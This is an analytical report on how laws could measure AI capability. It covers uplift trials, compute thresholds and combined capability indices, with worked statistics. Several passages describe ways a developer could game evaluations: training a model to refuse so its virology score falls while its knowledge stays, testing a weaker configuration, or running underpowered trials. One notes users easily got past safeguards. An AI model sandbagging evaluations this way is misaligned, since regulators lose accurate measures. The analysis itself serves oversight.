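Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the part in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, so n is about 317. Active Site would have needed more than four times as many volunteers.

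| Success rate without and with AI | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 1.6 | 36 |
| 6.6% and 33% | 5 | 32 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 2 | 317 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 10 | about 1,050 |

Detecting the tenfold increase on a very hard task takes almost thirty times as many participants as detecting the 1.6-fold increase on an easy one. Very hard tasks, including those that worry regulators most, are therefore the hardest to study.

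Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power, meaning a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success if it was real. Vaccaro and colleagues would require 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By that standard, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take about 525 people per group.

They also suggest planning a trial around the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. At Active Site's baseline, detecting an increase that large takes only about 53 people per group, even with 95% power, so the trial was large enough to detect it. Whether 153 volunteers were too few depends on how much uplift a law would allow. A fivefold limit would be lenient, since a model that raised beginners' success from 6.6% to 30% would stay below it.

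Romero-Severson and colleagues would abandon formal significance tests for this kind of study. They argue that people differ too much, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for such tests to work, so researchers should instead record in detail where each person succeeds or gets stuck. These records are useful for finding out how a model helps, but they don't provide a clear rule that a court could use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

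### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some commentators took Active Site's result as evidence that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. The models did well on written biology tests, but beginners who used them did little better in the lab than those who didn't, so the beginners seemed to lack practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They compared the AI group's conversations with the models to the volunteers' laboratory notebooks.

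They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with decisions that need no manual skill. Volunteers had to choose the right fragments from a stock and then the right method of joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. The obstacle therefore seemed to lie in the practical work. The notebooks told a different story, because many people had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones:

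| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 who had the right materials (the original count) or 41% of the 29 who were in a position to succeed (the new count). More than half of the 60 participants had gone wrong before manual skill could decide the outcome, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

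If all 60 had used the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the lab. But it gives some idea of how much a trial with better models could change the result.

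Practical skill hasn't dropped out of the explanation, since 17 of the 29 people with the right fragments and method still failed. The rest of the laboratory evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow healthy human cells, a skill that biologists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges their assumption that the task would be difficult. On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that it helps to watch somebody do the work. (A video is also a public record, so whatever it conveys is no longer entirely tacit.)

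Models can also be wrong about the equipment in front of the user. In preparatory sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based model in the main study did not seem to have this problem, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues more generally that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form others can use. SecureBio's reanalysis supports that view for one task but doesn't settle how much skill a beginner could acquire from text alone. Another trial with correct advice would be a much better test, because any remaining failures would be easier to attribute to the practical work.

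### The same models at a computer

A computer-based study published in the same month produced a far higher figure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the virology and pathogen tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available.

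Both studies used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference from Active Site's estimate of 1.42. The tasks are a more likely explanation. A novice at a computer can copy a good answer straight from the model, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure, and one mistake can ruin days of work.

The ratio also makes the gain look larger than it was in absolute terms. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts the novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a gain of 12 percentage points that still left most answers wrong. (These figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio presumably includes a statistical adjustment, perhaps for the mix of questions.) The sample was also modest. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice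 questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people who could program did the longer coding tasks.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Some volunteers must have overruled good answers or failed to ask for them. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to have three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They also define a ratio for the benefit of combining them:

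S = (people with AI) ÷ (the better of people alone and AI alone)

If S is below 1, as it often was here, the person would have done better to hand the whole task to the model. In that case, measured uplift would rise as people learned to trust the model more, even if the model didn't change.

Users at Active Site may also have missed some of the available help. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be useful when an experiment goes wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Poor use of the models is therefore only part of the explanation, and the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues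 found is probably another part.

In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, even though the models had their safeguards on. RAND's hacking trial found that safeguards got in the way more, but it covered a different subject and its questions about refusals were different.

### Trials with newer models

Trials of newer models have mostly gone back to written plans. Anthropic ran one in virology for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to *Section 2* of an online digest of the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without AI to 0.68 for those using the new model as an agent. Plans written with the new model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

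The scores give an uplift ratio of about 2.5. But if any one critical failure ruins the attempt, a plan with four works no better than a plan with seven, and we can't infer the ratio for working plans from the scores. The trend is still a reason for concern, because the number of critical failures fell by a third between two models. Average scores alone wouldn't show a regulator how close anyone had come to a plan without critical failures.

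By September 2026 Anthropic no longer considered its leading model below the threshold for known weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make one. Anyone who cites Active Site's trial as evidence that current models are safe is therefore relying on results from models that a leading developer has since far surpassed.

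No comparable laboratory trial has yet tested that judgement. In their November reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find greater uplift from newer models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change. After seeing the 2025 result, they gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. But they made those predictions before the reanalysis showed how many volunteers had failed because of mistakes that newer models avoid.

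### The case for making uplift the main measure

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should be central to safety testing. Question sets test a model by itself, although the threat is a person who uses it. In red-teaming, specialists try to make a model produce something dangerous. They usually stop once they succeed, without checking whether a user could act on the answer or could have found it with a search engine. Uplift studies test both. AI companies have promised to watch for this kind of help, but their tasks and scoring differ so much that nobody can compare their results.

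Aguirre and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators require developers to report on the uplift their models may provide. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, is more cautious. In an essay for METR (2026), he writes that trials may be "first among equals" but shouldn't be the only basis for judging risk. His trial covered one threat, a novice working alone with an existing procedure. Trials of expert teams would be much harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

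The link between uplift and harm is also better supported than it is for most proxies, though the evidence is still only opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% in the first survey. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters assumed that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group would complete the core tasks in a future trial. They therefore thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk of such an outbreak, because an attacker faces many other obstacles. The same forecasters had badly overestimated the real trial's result, so their figures are a rough guide at best.

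### When a law relies on a trial

Trials take longer than developing the models they are meant to test. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results six months later. Righetti points out that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new leading models came out during the trial. The volunteers got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The result therefore covers a changing set of models, whereas a legal duty would normally apply to one.

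Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He limits the idea to models that a company can restrict later if a trial finds a problem, which excludes models that people can download, since nobody can recall those. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to past trials, and running new trials only for spot checks and worrying predictions. The formula would need many trials to be reliable, but only a handful exist so far, and most used different tasks. It would also become outdated as users got better at working with AI.

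The baseline is also changing. When search engines, office software and phones all include AI, a comparison group without it is hard to find. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools despite the ban. OpenAI's framework fixes the baseline by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But people who have grown used to AI may be worse at searching without it than people were in 2021, which would exaggerate the model's contribution.

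Another solution is to compare a new model with an older one. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method works even if nobody is willing to work without AI. If a legal limit used it, though, the baseline would rise with every release, as in Meta's comparison with existing models. Five successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would multiply to a nineteenfold speed-up, but each comparison would show only 1.8 times. The method also fits California's law badly, because that law doesn't count another AI model as a public source of information.

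Cost is a smaller obstacle to uplift trials than the shortage of people who can organise them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. By comparison, Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and the LAB-Bench question set $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is fairly cheap once the volunteers are in place. But organising the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. A small developer could hardly do this for every release, so a law that required it would probably need a shared testing centre.

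Researchers can't run the most direct experiment, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved Active Site's study, and an outside group of experts authorised its publication. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep secure registers where researchers can record their study plans in advance without revealing dangerous methods to the public.

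Researchers therefore have to use harmless stand-ins, and it is hard to know how well these predict performance on dangerous tasks. Active Site's virus is easier to make than influenza, which would make beginners look more capable than they are. But the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, so the trial couldn't measure any help a model might give with setting one up. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a stand-in by how well it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They suggest a minimum R² of 0.25, which would leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers would still have to judge whether the results carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones.

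A court could easily misread "no significant uplift" as "no uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers name the largest uplift they would accept and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's intervals end at 2.62, so its trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase, but a doubling remains quite possible. The trial would therefore support a claim of safety under a fivefold legal limit but not under a twofold one.

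Without such a requirement, a developer would have a reason to run small trials. Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate from 6.6% to 33%. A developer that tests it on ten people per group, about the size of Anthropic's early trials, has about a one-in-four chance of getting a statistically significant result if it counts successes and failures. The rest of the time, it could truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift.

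## Training compute and combined scores as proxies

An uplift trial takes months and can't begin until the model exists. Training compute is more convenient because a developer can estimate it with a simple calculation before training starts. The EU, California and New York use it, but two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do, and better training methods have further weakened the link between compute and capability. Some researchers therefore want to add a single score that combines the results of many tests.

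### How to count the operations

For each fragment of text, or token, that a language model reads in training, each of its parameters takes part in about six operations. Predicting the next token takes two, because the program multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic. That gives a simple approximation:

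training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Smaller example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Larger example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |

*Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the figures for GPT-3's size and training text. The two example models are trained on the same text, but the smaller one falls below the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the larger one is well above it.

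The formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters might use 32 billion of them for each token. Training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Training compute doesn't even determine how much a model can know, because different combinations of model size and training text can use the same amount of compute. Training a model with 700 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found, the larger model could store ten times as many facts, though it would be trained on only a tenth as much text.

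An auditor can check the figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of these chips would perform 2.4 × 10^25 in 90 days. But chips spend part of a real training run waiting for data, so the true total is lower. If they average 40% of their rated speed, the total is 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, and if they average 42%, it is just over.

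There is no agreed standard method for counting training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and that growth soon outweighs a discrepancy of a few per cent. This is true of the trend, but the method matters a great deal to a company whose model lands near a threshold. The kind of operation counted also matters. California's law treats all integer and floating-point operations alike, although 8-bit operations are less precise than 16-bit ones and a modern chip can perform several times as many 8-bit operations per second.

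### What goes into the total

Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the compute total covers pretraining and everything else "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is text that another model writes for use in training. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the smaller example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic text adds 4 × 10^24 operations. This raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, which puts the model over the Act's threshold of 10^25.

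Companies also modify models that others have trained. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the larger example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, set a fixed figure instead. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model.

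The law that California did pass also counts later training, including any "other material modifications", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A company that downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to train it further has therefore made a frontier model. The company isn't necessarily a "frontier developer", though, because it must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations itself.

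In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining compute, for three reasons: the research linking compute to performance is based on pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew), and developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the count would never be final. The second reason has weakened since companies began putting so much compute into reinforcement learning. Even before then, the small addition was misleading, because improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite. If such an improvement adds 1% to the count, the count becomes more complete but hardly any closer to measuring the model's real ability.

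### The case for compute

The evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources used in training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and his colleagues found that loss falls as a small power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, close to their estimate, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Abilities are less predictable than loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training reached roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, but a person relying on the arithmetic still needs the correct answer.

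Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the first full case for compute thresholds. More compute generally means a more capable model, and more capable models are easier to misuse and more widely used, so their failures matter more. Training compute is easy to calculate. Developers know it before training begins, and a company that rents out chips can confirm it without learning how the model works. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

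One kind of manipulation is harder with compute than with the other proxies. A developer can lower a model's virology score by training it to refuse, without removing what it knows, but cutting training compute usually produces a weaker model. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which Heim and Koessler regard as gradual progress rather than evasion.

They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, and propose it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would have to be reported and tested, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. A regulator could demand some precautions at once, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

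Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the debate that followed SB 1047, mainly argues that regulators would have to test every model if they had no filter. Critics of compute thresholds usually want to measure dangerous capabilities directly. The article replies that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and that small companies could least afford them. Other filters, such as a model's number of users, are known only after release. Michigan legislators have proposed a threshold based on spending. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, and at least $5 million on one or more models. But cost has most of the same faults as compute, and it also changes with the price of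 chips.

The argument for using training compute as a filter is persuasive if dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones that used the most. But if a model can lead with a tenth of its rivals' compute, a filter based on the rivals' totals will miss it.

### Getting more from the same arithmetic

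Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves when researchers find better data, better model designs or better ways to adjust the parameters. Estimates of the pace differ widely. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which the improvements in language models were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. For an ability that once took 10^25 operations, the two estimates imply these later costs:

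| Years later | Doubling every nine months | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

On the faster estimate, a developer could use about 2.8 × 10^23 operations, less than GPT-3 took, to match a two-year-old model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training at the threshold takes about 10,300 A100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. The smaller run would take about 290 chips for the same period, which many universities could assemble.

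The calculation probably exaggerates what a small developer can do. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, using a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If researchers measured the sixfold gain on very large models, a smaller run won't get all of it. Even on the slower estimate, a fixed compute threshold loses most of its original meaning within three years.

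Efficiency gains seem to be a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out other changes that are reasons to raise it. Evaluators may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper chips make more small developers subject to it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. If they raise it, they will miss the efficient models, which may be as capable as the ones they originally meant to catch.

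Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would rise automatically as training runs grew. It would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected it to cover about 15 new models a year, which is a manageable number. But the threshold would depend on the most compute anyone had used, and a company with better algorithms could stay under it by using less.

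### Ability that the total misses

A compute count that includes reinforcement learning captures the extra operations, but a million operations spent on well-chosen problems may add more capability than a million spent on predicting ordinary text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

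A model also uses compute whenever it answers a question. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. If the user lets it reason for 50,000 tokens first, the compute for the answer rises about a hundredfold and the answer may be much better, but the training total is still 6.3 × 10^24. Transformer suggests that a law could count the compute used for answers too. Someone would have to decide how much reasoning to assume, because a developer can't know before release how long users will let the model reason.

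Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 operations and generating the text takes 4 × 10^24, which together are less than half the EU's threshold. The student also benefits from the teacher's training, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but Recital 111 doesn't expressly include that total in the student's. If it were included, a model trained on even a few pages of another model's text might have to count all of that model's training compute.

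Developers can also spread training across many sites, which makes it harder for an outsider to notice. Transformer argues that secret training of a leading model is very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is reasonable for large companies training expensive models, but it weakens as the number of chips needed falls from thousands to hundreds.

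Specialised biology models can raise concern at amounts of training compute that would be unremarkable for a language model. Evo 2, the genome model from the data-filtering experiments, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA sequence. The usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. The revoked US executive order would have covered Evo 2, because it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. A lower threshold for one field is easy to add, but legislators have to know in advance which fields need one.

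### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on social media and that many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the count includes operations used for reinforcement learning.

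Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more than compute to recent gains. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource". Companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of that work is not counted in any single model's total.

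Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, whatever they can do. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained one model above the compute threshold, because the California law applies to developers as well as models. A company that never trained a model above the threshold would not be covered at all, however high its revenue, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

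"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates companies' training runs from public clues, wrote that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the models below the threshold are mainly earlier ones in the mid-sized Opus series. If he is right, the threshold still covers the most capable Claude models but misses slightly less capable ones. In the findings that introduce SB 53, as archived by AGORA, California's legislators wrote that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

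backslashN worries more about international agreements. One proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, drew the conclusion that covert projects would be easier and a pause in development would have to be shorter.

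Nesov thinks it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it. The training figure and the factor of three are both his guesses, and another year of discoveries would make the requirement much smaller.

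### Keeping or lowering the line

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to 机器之心. The proposal would bring more of its own models under the law, so it isn't simply an attempt to burden rivals. The threshold would need to be lowered again as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction makes up for about 15 months of progress, and if it doubles every nine months, the reduction makes up for about 30 months. The 10^26 threshold entered American policy in October 2023, more than three years before Kaplan wrote, so on either estimate a model trained with 10^25 operations today is more capable than one trained with 10^26 was then.

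David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. He wrote in October that a draft federal bill using 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a second statement, on 30 November, in which he said that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line, and that rules large companies can easily afford might cripple small ones.

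Four days later Kaplan's disclosure undercut the comparison, since most of the Claude models he described are within a factor of ten of the proposed line and some may be much closer. The disclosure doesn't affect the point about cost. Compute used to separate rich developers from poor ones fairly well, but it does so less well as training becomes cheaper. A legislature that wants to protect small firms can exempt them by revenue, as California does for its heavier duties, and set the compute line for other reasons. But a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, so a revenue exemption may leave dangerous models uncovered.

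Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues for keeping the definition narrow and the same in every state, because developers might otherwise have to comply with a dozen different state laws. It considers SB 53 flawed but a possible model for the rest of the country. Uniformity would save companies money whatever threshold the states chose, including one that exempted most of this year's Claude models.

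California will have to choose soon, because the California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027. Its deadline for public comments was 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published. The governor's broader plan, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the state intends to test every company's models, it will face the cost problem that Transformer described.

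### One scale for many tests

A regulator who distrusts compute could measure capability more directly. A capability index combines many tests and keeps its scale as old tests become saturated and new ones replace them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the method in Ho and colleagues' paper. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

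1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1:

| Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 180 | 99% | 95% |

One model has taken only the easy test and scored 73%, while another has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. Looking up these scores in the table gives capabilities of 140 and 150, so the second model is more capable despite its lower score. In practice nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known results. This works only if enough models have taken more than one test, since otherwise there is no way to compare the difficulty of the easy test with that of the hard one.

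The numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch AI originally set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In the example, scoring ten points higher multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7, but the multiple would be different for a test with a different slope.

A combined score is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. A legal limit of 155 would fall inside that interval, so the company could cite the calculation to argue that the model was under the limit, and the regulator could cite it to argue the opposite. Epoch AI has also changed its method, moving the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its list of recent work. A statute would therefore have to specify which version applies and what happens to a model that passes under one version and fails under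 another.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to an online summary, *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This could account for part of the three-point difference.

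Kaplan argues that a capability score is harder to distort than loss, because to lower it a company must either sell a worse product or lie. But a company could also lower its score by testing the model in a weaker configuration than it could run in, and truthfully reporting the result for that configuration. Outside evaluators with full access could catch this, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let some in.

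A capability score also arrives late. Anthropic's staff were already using its newest internal model by the time the company could report that it scored 186.3, almost seven points above any Claude it had released. Developers might forecast the score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that predict a combined score from compute or release date, then use that score to predict how well models will perform as agents. A forecast could give early notice, but a court would presumably want the measured score before imposing a fine.

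### A reference model and a hidden subject

A legislature that uses a combined score still has to choose a threshold. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposed a way to make that comparison. The method uses principal component analysis to combine a model's results on many tests into one score, then compares that score with a reference model's. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming and science too, so this sum usually resembles a measure of general ability.

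Suppose a regulator uses four tests. On each of them, current models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. The first component then gives the four tests equal weight and accounts for 85% of the variation. On a convenient scale, a model's combined score is the average number of standard deviations by which it beats the mean:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General science | Virology | Combined score |
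|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 95% | 0.88 |

Model A scores above the reference model and is therefore subject to extra duties, although it has the least knowledge of virology of the three. Model B has by far the most, but the duties don't apply to it because it scores below the reference. The calculation is correct, and 85% is a substantial share of the variation, but the regulator's main concern lies in the other 15%.

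Different weights would give a different answer. If the regulator replaced the general science test with a second virology test, on which each model scored the same as on the first, and kept equal weights, Model B would score 1.75 and Model A 0.5. An index built mostly from mathematics and programming tests, which are plentiful and easy to mark, will mostly reflect those subjects. That may be adequate for a law about AI that speeds up AI research, but it is a poor basis for a law about biological weapons.

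Real models are rarely as lopsided as Model B, since the same general training tends to improve every subject. But they do differ by field, as Beam and GPT-6.2 Astra did on the biology tests. Developers can also make a model lopsided on purpose. For example, filtering virology out of the training data would produce a model like Model A, and its combined score would only slightly reflect the precaution.

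The analysis offers a way to find unusual models. A combined score of 0.88 predicts a virology result of about 69%, and Model B's actual result is 26 points higher. A regulator could publish such gaps and examine any model with a large one. But a model that is excellent at everything would have no gap, and it might be the most dangerous of the group. To catch that model, the regulator would also need a separate limit for virology, and neither the combined score nor the reference model shows where to set it.

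## Writing a threshold rule from imperfect measures

None of the main candidates meets all five demands on a legal measure:

| Measure | Defined unit | Comparable across models | Linked to harm | Hard to manipulate | Open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | Yes | On a shared text | Very weakly | No | With access to the model |
| Fact-recall probes | By convention | Partly, since models differ in how often they guess | Weakly | No | Yes |
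| Hazardous-knowledge tests | By convention | On the same test, until most models pass | Low scores more than high ones | No | Partly, since the best questions are secret |
| Uplift studies | No | Rarely, since people and tasks differ | More than the others | Partly | Slowly and at great cost |
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Weakly, and less each year | More than the others | Yes, from records of chip use |

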